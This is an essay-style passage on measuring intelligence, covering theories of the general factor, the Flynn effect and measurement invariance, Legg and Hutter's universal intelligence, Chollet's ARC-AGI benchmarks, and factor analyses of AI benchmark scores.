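If vocabulary and reasoning each have a limit of 12, and each adds half its own level to the other (a strength of 0.5), both grow to 24, since 12 + 0.5 × 24 = 24. If a child's limit for vocabulary is 15 instead, vocabulary reaches 28 and reasoning 26, although the limit for reasoning is still 12. If the two limits are unrelated and vary equally from child to child, the final abilities have a correlation of 0.8. With a strength of only 0.2, the correlation is still 0.38.

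If many abilities all help each other equally, mutualism gives exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings, so no number of test scores collected on one day could tell the two models apart. But mutualism also predicts how abilities grow, and *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* describes a test of this prediction on young people who took the same tests twice. Those who began with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight.

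In both studies, a mutualism model fitted better than its rivals, but the effects in the older group were small. Starting vocabulary accounted for about 4% of the differences in reasoning gains, and starting reasoning for about 2% of the differences in vocabulary gains. Both studies were observational, so something else, such as good teaching, might have helped both abilities.

### Overlapping processes

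Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory revises Thomson's idea. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, divide the processes into two kinds. Executive processes, which control attention and keep information in mind, are useful in nearly every test. Other processes matter only in one area, such as language or spatial reasoning. All tests therefore correlate to some extent, and tests from the same area correlate more.

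In Thomson's theory, strength in one process makes up for weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway think it often doesn't. Suppose somebody has a 90% chance of managing the verbal part of a question but only a 50% chance of keeping the whole question in mind. Their chance of answering correctly is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, and even a perfect vocabulary would raise it only to 50%. A person with weak executive processes will do badly on most tests, whatever the subject.

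Process overlap theory can explain a finding that scores on different tests correlate more strongly among people of low ability, but van der Maas and colleagues say that mutualism can explain it too. Kovacs and Conway used their process overlap theory to simulate test scores without any general ability, and found that a model with a general factor still fitted the scores. The good fit of such a model is therefore weak evidence that *g* causes anything.

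Researchers could separate the theories better by changing one ability and following the others. If tests share processes, improving a shared process should immediately raise scores on every test that uses it. If abilities help each other grow, as mutualism proposes, the benefit should spread over months or years. The evidence so far is thin. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that training one ability often does little for others, but they reply that their model needs only weak links between a few abilities. Breit and colleagues found low stability in small children, which fits mutualism because the links have had little time to work. The trend with age remained after a correction for less reliable tests. But a single general ability that changes quickly in early childhood could also explain the low stability. Van der Maas and colleagues think that all three explanations may be partly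 right.

### What the score would have to be

By Borsboom's definition, a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Van der Maas and colleagues compare temperature with an economic index. The readings of several poor thermometers in different rooms rise and fall together because the temperature affects them all. An economic index also summarises many figures that tend to move together, but it does not make companies prosper. On Spearman's theory, an IQ is like a temperature, whereas Kovacs and Conway (2019) say that it is an index of specific abilities.

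If an IQ test is only an index, it is not a valid measure of general intelligence by Borsboom's definition, because there is no general intelligence to cause the scores. It could still predict school grades, and some of its parts might be valid measures of narrower abilities, such as working memory. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* criticizes psychologists for often confusing the *g* they calculate from scores with a brain mechanism supposed to produce it. The calculated *g* certainly exists, but it describes correlations between scores.

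Brain research has not found the mechanism behind IQ scores. Akbay describes a 1988 study by Richard Haier in which people with higher scores showed less brain activity while solving puzzles, which suggested that their brains were more efficient. In later studies with harder tasks, high scorers showed more activity in the regions that the task required. People with the same IQ can also have quite different brain sizes and patterns of activity. Similarly, many arrangements of molecules can have the same temperature, but physicists know what those arrangements have in common.

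### Whether ability is a quantity

Joel Michell's objection would matter even if *g* existed. He holds that measuring means finding how many units of a quantity something contains, and that this makes sense only if the quantity has an additive structure. A length of 5 metres is made up of lengths of 2 and 3 metres. Nobody has shown that an intelligence of 120 is similarly made up of smaller intelligences, or that the difference between 100 and 110 equals the difference between 130 and 140.

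IQ points look equal because of how test makers assign them. A modern test gives 115 to somebody who does better than 84% of people of the same age, and 130 to somebody who does better than about 98%. If we put wealth on the same scale, the step from 115 to 130 would cover far more money than the step from 100 to 115. In 1937 Terman and Maud Merrill wrote that they could get equal units only if intelligence followed the bell-shaped normal curve, and that they could check this only if they already had equal units. They described themselves as "having to assume the answer in advance", the same problem De Luc faced with his thermometers.

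Borsboom and Mellenbergh answer that latent variable models, which infer an unobserved quantity from people's answers, do test the assumption. In the simplest of these models, the odds that a person solves a problem depend only on the person's ability minus the problem's difficulty. If Ann's odds on one problem are 4 to 1 and Ben's are 2 to 1, hers are twice as good, and they must be twice as good on every other problem. On a harder problem where Ben's odds are 1 to 2, Ann's must therefore be 1 to 1, a 50% chance. Researchers can check this by grouping people who have the same total score. If people in Ann's group solve the harder problem 70% of the time, the model is wrong.

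This is a real test. It resembles the way Thalos would compare gases at different pressures and volumes, and it has the same limitation. The answers would fit equally well if ability were divided by difficulty on another scale, so they do not show which differences in ability are equal. Michell has also pointed out the odd fact that all the model's information about distances comes from chance errors. If people never made them, they would solve every problem below their level and fail every problem above it, and their answers would only put them in order. I think the modellers have shown that ability could be a quantity, but Michell is right that they have not shown that it is.

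In a 1969 article, notorious for its claims about heredity and race, Jensen wrote that "intelligence, like electricity, is easier to measure than to define". Spearman had made the same comparison in 1904. Physicists did measure electricity before they knew about electrons, but they had checks that intelligence tests lack. They could show that charge is conserved, and that the same current produces predictable effects on a magnet, a wire and a chemical solution.

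Jensen later hoped to put intelligence on a ratio scale, like those of physics, by timing how fast people react to simple signals. Reaction time is on a ratio scale, since 600 milliseconds is twice as long as 300, but that doesn't mean a person who reacts twice as fast is twice as intelligent. Similarly, the height of a mercury column in millimetres is on a ratio scale, but a column twice as high doesn't mean that something is twice as hot.

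### Tests that check each other

Akbay calls the history of intelligence testing "degenerate bootstrapping". Bootstrapping is the mutual correction between concepts and instruments that improved the thermometer. Akbay accepts that every new science has to start this way, but argues that the corrections in intelligence testing were circular.

Binet wanted a more objective measure than teachers' opinions, but checked his test against those opinions. In 1919 Terman defended his test's validity by pointing out that different examiners got similar results with it, which shows only that it was reliable. When he revised the test in 1937, he judged the new version by how well it agreed with the old one. David Wechsler, who designed the best-known tests for adults, criticised this kind of evidence and then used it himself. The makers of the Scottish test likewise compared it with Terman's in about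 1,000 children and found a correlation of about 0.8.

Terman chose questions that gave a nearly normal distribution of scores, and he and Merrill dropped some that favoured one sex, so neither the bell curve nor the small difference between the sexes on his test can count as a discovery about intelligence. Akbay adds that school grades are not an independent check, because exams and intelligence tests involve similar tasks, and that brain researchers often judge their measurements by their correlation with IQ.

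The charge of circularity is fair to much of this work, but not to all the evidence. A score from 1932 helps predict who will be alive in the 1990s, and survival is a check independent of intelligence tests. Such a check cannot show that the score has a single cause. Melting ice showed that heat and temperature are different things. Psychologists need a comparable case, in which the score changes but some of the things it might measure do not. Their best candidate is the large rise in scores from one generation to the next.

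## Rising test scores: the Flynn effect as a test of the measure

The average IQ stays at 100 however well a generation does, because test makers try each new edition on a fresh sample and set that sample's average to 100. In the early 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, noticed that this resetting had hidden a rise in performance. People who took both an old edition and a new one usually scored higher on the old one. An American child who scored 100 against the sample of 1972 would have scored about 108 against the sample of 1947. Children had got better at the tests, so a child had to do better than before to score 100.

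Flynn recalls in *Solving the IQ Puzzle* that in November 1984 a Dutch researcher sent him data showing enormous gains in test scores among Dutch men in a single generation. He collected more data and in 1987 published results from 14 nations, all showing gains. Psychologists now call the rise the Flynn effect.

### Twenty points in thirty years

The best evidence came from armed forces, because some of them had given nearly every young man the same test for decades. The Dutch military used 40 problems from Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker chooses the missing piece of a grid of patterns. Between 1952 and 1982, the average score of Dutch eighteen-year-olds rose by about 20 IQ points. Gains in the 14 countries ranged from 5 to 25 points in a generation.

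Some of the largest gains were on puzzles like Raven's, which many psychologists had expected to change least because they use no words and little school knowledge. Norwegian recruits improved at matrices while their scores on other tests fell. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* gives average gains of three points a decade for full IQ tests, three to four for "fluid" tests, which call for reasoning with unfamiliar material, and two for "crystallized" tests, which draw on knowledge.

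Flynn did not believe that gains this large could all be gains in intelligence. If the Dutch had become 20 points more intelligent, a quarter of them would have passed 130, a common threshold for giftedness that about 2% had passed before. The share above 150 would have risen from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 44. Flynn thought such a country should be enjoying a cultural renaissance, but he found no one who had noticed one. He concluded that the tests measure something only weakly connected with intelligence.

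His calculation assumes that everyone gained the same amount. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that Danish gains from the 1950s to the 1980s were greatest among low scorers, and such gains produce no extra geniuses. But gains among low scorers can't account for the whole Dutch rise. If only the lower half had improved, its members would have had to gain 40 points on average, which would have put them well above the upper half.

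At three points a decade, the average person in 1900 would have had an IQ of about 70 by the standards of 2000, near the usual threshold for intellectual disability. This also seems implausible because, as Flynn pointed out, people at the time could follow the rules of baseball.

In later work Flynn explained the gains by new habits of thought. IQ tests include questions about what two things, such as a dog and a rabbit, have in common. The expected answer is that both are mammals. Flynn suggested that an American in 1900 would have been more likely to say that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. They could have understood the classification but would have seen little point in it. Schools and modern jobs have since taught people to sort things into abstract categories and to reason about hypothetical cases. On the main American test for children, scores on this kind of question rose by about 24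 points between 1947 and 2002, while arithmetic scores rose by only about 2.

On this account, people acquired a useful skill, but their great-grandparents were not stupid for lacking it. The explanation fits the uneven gains well, though Flynn already knew about those gains when he proposed it.

### Scores that began to fall

In several countries, the rise has since reversed. The Nordic review reports declines among Norwegian conscripts from the mid-1990s, in Finland after 1997 and in Denmark from the early 2000s. Science Norway describes a study of nearly 400,000 American adults tested between 2006 and 2018, in which scores fell most among people aged 18 to 22. The participants were volunteers who took the tests online, so some of the fall may reflect a change in who volunteered.

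Some researchers blamed the decline on less able parents having more children. Others suggested immigration. Either could lower a country's average by changing which families its children come from, but neither would make a younger brother score worse than an older one. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) tested these explanations by comparing brothers among Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991, and found the rise, the turning point and the decline within families.

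More men were missing scores towards the end of the period. TheScienceBreaker's *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* explains that these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the real decline was larger than the raw data suggested. After a correction for this, the trend between brothers matched the trend in the whole population, so something in the men's surroundings must have changed. The brothers' scores don't show whether that change affected their general ability or only how well they did on this particular test.

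### Equal ability, unequal scores

Psychologists try to separate these two possibilities by testing for measurement invariance. A test is invariant between two cohorts if people with the same level of the latent variable have the same expected score, whichever cohort they belong to.

Suppose three subtests depend on one ability, and the average ability in the earlier cohort is 0. The expected score on each subtest is a base score of 10 plus the person's ability multiplied by a loading, the number of points that one extra unit of ability adds. The loadings are 3 for vocabulary, 2 for arithmetic and 3 for matrices. The later cohort is equal in ability, but its members grew up with pattern puzzles, which adds 4 points to everybody's matrices score.

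| | Earlier cohort, ability 0 | Later cohort, ability 0 | Later cohort if ability had risen by 0.5 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 10 | 10 | 11.5 |
| Arithmetic | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Matrices | 10 | 14 | 11.5 |
| Total | 30 | 34 | 34 |

The total score rises by 4 whether the later cohort is more able or just more used to puzzles. The subtest scores distinguish the two cases, because a real rise in ability would have raised all three in proportion to their loadings.

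A statistician would check this in stages, first fitting a model with one ability behind all the subtests to both cohorts, while letting each cohort have its own loadings and base scores. The next stage is to require the loadings to be equal. The invented data still fit, because adding 4 to everybody's matrices score in the later cohort does not change the correlations within that cohort. An investigator who stopped here would wrongly conclude that the test worked the same way for both cohorts.

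In the last stage the base scores must be equal too, so that only a change in ability can move the averages. A single change in ability then has to account for changes of 0, 0 and 4 in the averages. A rise of about 0.55 comes closest, but it predicts gains of 1.6, 1.1 and 1.6. If the model fits much worse than it did at the previous stage, the statistician rejects invariance. The total score then doesn't mean the same thing in the two cohorts. In the example, a total of 38 corresponds to an ability of 1 in the earlier cohort and 0.5 in the later one.

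### What generations of real people show

In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues applied this method to data from five intelligence tests in the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. The data included scores from Estonian schoolchildren on the same test in the 1930s and the 1990s. None of the five tests was invariant. Scores on some subtests had risen by more or less than any common change in ability could explain, so the gains were not simply gains in what the tests were supposed to measure. This doesn't rule out some rise in ability.

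Scores may have risen partly because people changed how they take tests. On a multiple-choice test with five options, someone who guesses at ten questions instead of leaving them blank will get two more right on average. Olev Must and Aasa Must later found that Estonian children were leaving fewer questions blank than before and giving more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

Mark Fox and Ainsley Mitchum made Flynn's idea about abstract thinking more specific. They proposed that people born more recently are better at seeing that two things play the same role in a pattern even when they look nothing alike. If so, the cohorts should differ most on particular problems. In 2013 they compared answers to Raven's matrices from people born around 1940 and around 1990, and found the differences they had predicted. When an older and a younger person had the same total score, the older one had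 typically worked out more of the rules behind the patterns. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* (Fox and Mitchum, 2014) extended the test to letter and word series, using cohorts of the same age. This work supports Flynn's account better than the uneven gains do, because Fox and Mitchum predicted where invariance would fail.

*To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) found uneven gains on a larger set of subtests. It analysed the scores of 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, who took three editions of the same test between 1957 and 1999. General ability rose by an estimated 3 IQ points or so per decade of birth, but eight of the 11 subtests did not change in proportion to their loadings on general ability. The gain per decade was about 3 points more than expected on Coding, where children copy symbols under a time limit, and about 3 points less than expected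 on Vocabulary.

These sizes are rough because the model with a single general ability fit the data poorly. It scored about 0.62 on two measures of fit for which researchers usually want more than 0.95. The analysis also checked one subtest at a time, on the assumption that the other ten reflected only general ability.

Giangrande and colleagues reject the conclusion that such gains are "hollow". They argue that the general factor is a statistical summary and shouldn't be equated with intelligence. They also point out that the mental effects of iodine deficiency don't follow the general factor exactly either, yet nobody dismisses those effects as unimportant. This is a good reason to take the gains seriously, but it doesn't make an IQ of 100 in 1957 equal to an IQ of 100 in 1999.

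The Norwegian armed forces have used an unchanged test since 1954, so new editions do not complicate comparisons over time. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that the rise up to 1993 came mostly from figure matrices, and the later decline mostly from word comprehension and numerical reasoning. They attribute neither to a change in general ability. The decline was therefore not a reversal of the earlier rise, although it would look like one on a graph of total scores. The Nordic review mentions two likely causes: people now leave calculations to digital devices, and some words in the old test have gone out of use.

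Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, report declines in reasoning with figures on a measure that did pass the test of invariance. In Austria, by contrast, scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between tests weakened. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* suggests that people are becoming more specialised. However, the share of participants in the top two of five educational levels rose from 34% to 58%, so the samples also differed in education. Weaker correlations also don't show that average ability has fallen, since correlations can change while averages stay the same.

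### Ranking one cohort and comparing two

A test that fails to compare generations accurately can still rank people well within one generation. In the invented example, everybody in the later cohort gets the same 4 extra points, so their order doesn't change and their scores predict school grades as well as before. James Joule had a similar problem with a thermometer. Over 38 years, he found that its reading in melting ice rose by about one degree Fahrenheit, because the glass was slowly shrinking. The thermometer could still show which of two rooms was warmer, but anyone comparing its readings across the decades without a correction would have found warming that had not happened.

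Joule could correct his thermometer because ice still melted at the same temperature. Psychologists have no such fixed point, because they don't know of anyone whose ability is the same as that of an eighteen-year-old in 1952. Lenski can thaw his ancestral bacteria and let them compete again, but if psychologists retested the recruits of 1952 in old age, ageing would affect the scores along with everything else that had changed.

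The drift matters to people near a cutoff. If scores rise three points a decade, somebody who scores 73 on a test with twenty-year-old norms would score about 67 on one with current norms. Giangrande and colleagues note that IQ cutoffs affect diagnoses of intellectual disability and whether an American court can impose the death penalty.

Testing for invariance is somewhat like checking that momentum is conserved, because in both cases several measurements have to fit one account and may fail to. But conservation concerns a total before and after an event, whereas invariance concerns whether a test works the same way in two groups. Because energy is conserved, physicists could calculate how much was missing from beta decay, which helped lead them to the neutrino. Psychologists have no expected total to compare scores with, because no law requires a generation to be as able as its parents.

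When invariance fails, the subtests give conflicting results, but the conflict alone doesn't show how much ability has changed or which subtest is at fault. In the example, vocabulary and arithmetic stayed level while matrices rose by 4. If matrices is the sound subtest, ability has risen by 1.33, and the other two have become harder by 4 and about 2.7 points. That could happen if the vocabulary test contained many obsolete words and people had stopped doing sums by hand. An investigator needs evidence from outside the scores to decide which subtest has kept its meaning.

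Passing the test isn't conclusive either. If practice at taking tests had added 1.5 points to vocabulary, 1 to arithmetic and 1.5 to matrices, the scores would look exactly as if ability had risen by 0.5.

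## Exact definitions of intelligence that are hard to apply

An exact definition of intelligence already existed when Muehlhauser suggested that AI researchers could make do with a rough one for the time being. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions that psychologists had given since Binet and found that most describe an individual who has to succeed in partly unknown surroundings. They condensed this into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and defined each part of the phrase mathematically. Unlike IQ, which is easy to measure but whose meaning psychologists dispute, the resulting number has a clear meaning, but nobody can calculate it.

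### Every environment at once

In Legg and Hutter's scheme, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent, which can be a program or a person pressing keys, chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, but a good player keeps track of the results in case the coins are biased.

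An agent's success depends partly on when we stop counting its reward. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns the first has 90 and the second has 36, but the second takes the lead after 640 turns. Legg and Hutter did not want to choose a time limit, so they allowed only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

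Legg and Hutter included every such environment that a computer can simulate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally, and the simpler ones were given more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests also reward this preference. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next.

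An environment's complexity, *K*, is its Kolmogorov complexity, here the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but not complex, because a short program can print it. The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ*V*,

where *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and Σ adds up the results for all of them. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Complexity is not the same as difficulty, since an elaborate world that pays the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

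Suppose there are only three environments. In each, the agent makes ten presses, choosing between a left and a right button. Each correct press earns a reward of 0.1. One agent always presses left. The other is a simple learner that presses right first, then repeats a press if it earned a reward and switches buttons if it didn't.

| Paying button | Always left earns | Learner earns | Program length | Weight |
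|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2 bits | 1/4 |
| Right | 0 | 1.0 | 3 bits | 1/8 |
| Left and right in turn | 0.5 | 0 | 4 bits | 1/16 |

The learner earns nothing in the last environment because it always switches to the button that has just stopped paying. Its total score is 0.225 + 0.125 = 0.35, compared with 0.25 + 0.031 = 0.281 for the agent that always presses left. But in another programming language, the last two programs might have lengths of 4 and 3 bits instead of 3 and 4. The learner would then score 0.2875 and the other agent 0.3125, so the agent that learns nothing would rank higher.

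### No way to calculate it, and no neutral language

To find *K*, a tester would have to check that no shorter program simulates the same environment. Some of the shorter programs run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which of them will ever finish. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this as the reason universal intelligence is incomputable. A tester can improve an estimate by finding shorter programs, but will never know how close it is.

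A deeper problem is that the measure depends on the choice of language. Legg and Hutter measure program length on a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes the language. For many purposes the choice hardly matters, because a program can translate one language into another. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, a complexity of a million bits changes by at most 0.1%. But in the formula for universal intelligence, the complexity *K* is an exponent, so 1,000 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

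Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how bad this can be with an environment in which the first action decides everything. One choice leads to "heaven", where the agent gets full reward forever, and the other to "hell", where it gets none. They choose the weights so that this environment counts for 0.999 of the total. Every agent that begins with the right action scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however cleverly it behaves in other environments. Cutting the weight of all other environments to a thousandth amounts to making their programs only about ten bits longer.

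Leike and Hutter used constructions like this to prove that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, comes as close as we like to the top score on some reference machine. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score on the machine used to define it but can come close to the lowest on another. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

A program that only predicts can recover from a bad choice of machine, because it learns from each wrong prediction. An agent may not recover, because if its starting assumptions strongly suggest that leaving its usual path leads to a disaster it can't escape, it stays on the path and never finds out that those assumptions are wrong.

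Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but such machines are hard to rule out because no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by the length of the programs they need to simulate one another, and found that the calculation never converges. We could instead require a short translator to and from a standard machine, but we would still have to choose the standard. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is also arbitrary, but it never changes which of two bodies is hotter.

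*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, and so objects to weighting them by simplicity at all. I think this is fair. Preferring simple explanations may be a good habit, but it doesn't follow that success in a simple environment should count for a thousand times more than success in one that takes ten more bits to describe.

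### Sampling the sum

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided calculating *K* by generating environments from random programs. If a coin toss decides each bit of a program, a particular 3-bit program comes up one time in 8 and a particular 4-bit program one time in 16. Simple environments therefore come up more often, and an agent's average reward over a large sample estimates a quantity closely related to its universal intelligence.

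The agents they tested came out in the expected order. This is encouraging, but it is much like Binet's evidence that his test agreed with teachers' opinions. They also tried only one reference machine, so the result does not show whether the order would be the same on another. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* suggests another way to make the definition computable, by counting a program's running time as well as its length. This deals with programs that never finish, but someone still has to choose the reference machine.

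### Skill and what it cost

In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote simple programs to take ordinary IQ tests. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports that the programs scored about as well as people. Hardly anyone would call such programs intelligent, because their programmers knew what kinds of questions to expect and could prepare the programs for them.

The AI researcher François Chollet built his definition around this problem. A programmer or a large enough supply of training data can give a system almost any skill, so a high score tells us little unless we know how the system came by it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. If we leave out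 the averaging over tasks and possible courses of training, his formula has the form

skill × difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Prior knowledge is how much of what the task requires the system had from the start, and experience is how much it picked up in training. Difficulty is how much of the solution the training could not have supplied. If the training contains every answer, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit, however well it performs.

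Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task of difficulty 0.5, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 0.7. The first has an efficiency of (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1 and the second has an efficiency of (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5, although they would score the same on a test of skill alone.

Chollet argued that we should compare general AI with human intelligence on tasks that require roughly the knowledge people have, rather than across every possible environment. This avoids Legg and Hutter's infinite sum, but his formula still measures information by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it either. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, praises the definition but doubts that acquiring skills efficiently is all that people mean by intelligence.

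### Puzzles in place of the formula

Chollet published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), instead of calculating the formula. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid.

The design is meant to hold the terms of the formula steady. The puzzles require only "core knowledge" that people acquire early in life, such as what an object is and how to count. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, which limits useful practice, and the organisers hide the tasks used for official scores. The score is then just the share of puzzles solved, without dividing by anything. This works well for comparing people with similar backgrounds, but less well for AI systems that have trained on enormous amounts of text or on thousands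 of similar puzzles, because the score is not adjusted for that experience.

The ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1. In the 2024 competition, the best AI score rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, followed in 2025. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle without training, but the winner of that year's competition solved only 24%.

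A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed to end the contest. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. If this model needed far less experience than the winner, it could be more intelligent by Chollet's definition, even though it ranks much lower on the leaderboard.

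### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 simple games with no stated rules or goal. A player has to explore, work out what counts as winning and plan how to get there. To find out how well people do, the organisers paid members of the public in San Francisco about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they won. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that participants saw each game once and had a single attempt. Between them, the participants solved every game.

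The Decoder reported at the launch that every leading AI model scored below 1%. In a later test, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models often identified what a single action did without working out the general rule, and sometimes mistook the game for one from their training data.

These low scores soon rose, partly because of changes to the software that connects a model to the game. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long records. The organisers now publish results for two set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses an adapter that also preserves the model's internal reasoning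 between moves.

| Model | Standard set-up | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard set-up, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, according to Faisal. One model's scores in the two set-ups differ by more than 30 points, probably because the set-ups measure different things. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly, so memory is a relevant difference. The kind of glass in a mercury thermometer was an irrelevant one, and Regnault rejected those thermometers because their readings changed with it. A score therefore means little unless the set-up is reported with it.

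ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Chollet's idea of efficiency than the grid puzzles did, because the organisers also count actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The organisers also publish costs, which were about $26,000 for the full test in the standard set-up. None of these figures includes what the model learned before its first game.

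### A better instrument or a moving target

When systems master one version, the organisers conclude that AI has gained a particular ability and look for another that it lacks. ARC Prize (2025) said that the earlier puzzles had detected the arrival of models that reason step by step, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) still needed new ideas. After the 2026 results, the organisers cited mathematical proofs found with AI, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, as a sign that AI can work through open problems once someone has stated them formally. They plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas.

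One can compare this to the way thermometers improved, for example when their makers switched from boiling water to steam. Chollet's definition has stayed the same since 2019, and so have the limit on prior knowledge and the rule that ordinary people must be able to solve the tasks. If a system can pass by trying huge numbers of possible rules, or by practising on similar puzzles, the test has a flaw that a new version can remove.

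There are also good reasons to say that the target moves. A new thermometer had to agree with the old one wherever people trusted the old one, whereas the organisers choose tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. Low scores at launch are therefore partly a result of that choice. The versions also share no scale. The fall from 55.5% in 2024 to 24% in 2025 reflects a change of test rather than a decline in AI.

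*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Competitors' methods support this worry. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Its developers combined many techniques, including further training on records of the system's own attempts at tasks, though not on the test games. The scores can't show whether they built a good general learner or a system well prepared for ARC.

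The revisions are easier to defend given the organisers' stated aim, which is to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. They define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The gap changes whenever AI does, so finding what remains of it requires new tasks. It closes when nobody can devise a task that people learn easily and AI does not, which gives the series an end point. But the size of the gap does not measure a system's intelligence, and a score of 50% does not mean that a system is halfway to AGI.

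ARC-AGI-4 will show whether the organisers keep to this aim. Most people can work out the rule of a simple game in a few minutes, but far fewer can produce a new idea on demand. If ordinary people cannot solve its tasks, a low AI score will no longer show a gap between AI and people.

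## One number for AI capability: shared factors and the Epoch Capabilities Index

ARC-AGI tests one kind of task at a time, but developers usually report a new AI model's scores on many benchmarks, in subjects such as programming, mathematics and science. A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. Spearman saw the same pattern in schoolchildren, and researchers have applied his kind of analysis to AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the pattern to give each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

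### Ten benchmarks, one factor

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76. If all the loadings were equal, they would be about 0.87, and the correlation between any two benchmarks would be about 0.75. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the main factor in batteries of human tests usually accounts for only 40% to 60% of the variance.

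Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks measure the same thing. But models also differ enormously in size, and this could produce a strong factor by itself. Here are invented scores for two small models and two large ones:

| | Chemistry | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Small model A | 20 | 30 |
| Small model B | 30 | 20 |
| Large model C | 70 | 80 |
| Large model D | 80 | 70 |

Chemistry and programming scores correlate at 0.92 across the four models because the large models had more training in everything. Among models of the same size, the one with the higher chemistry score has the lower programming score. Shoe size similarly correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Release date also contributes to correlations between benchmarks, since later models are usually trained with more computing power and better data. The correlations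 alone are not enough to determine whether more training builds one ability that every benchmark draws on or many separate abilities that improve together.

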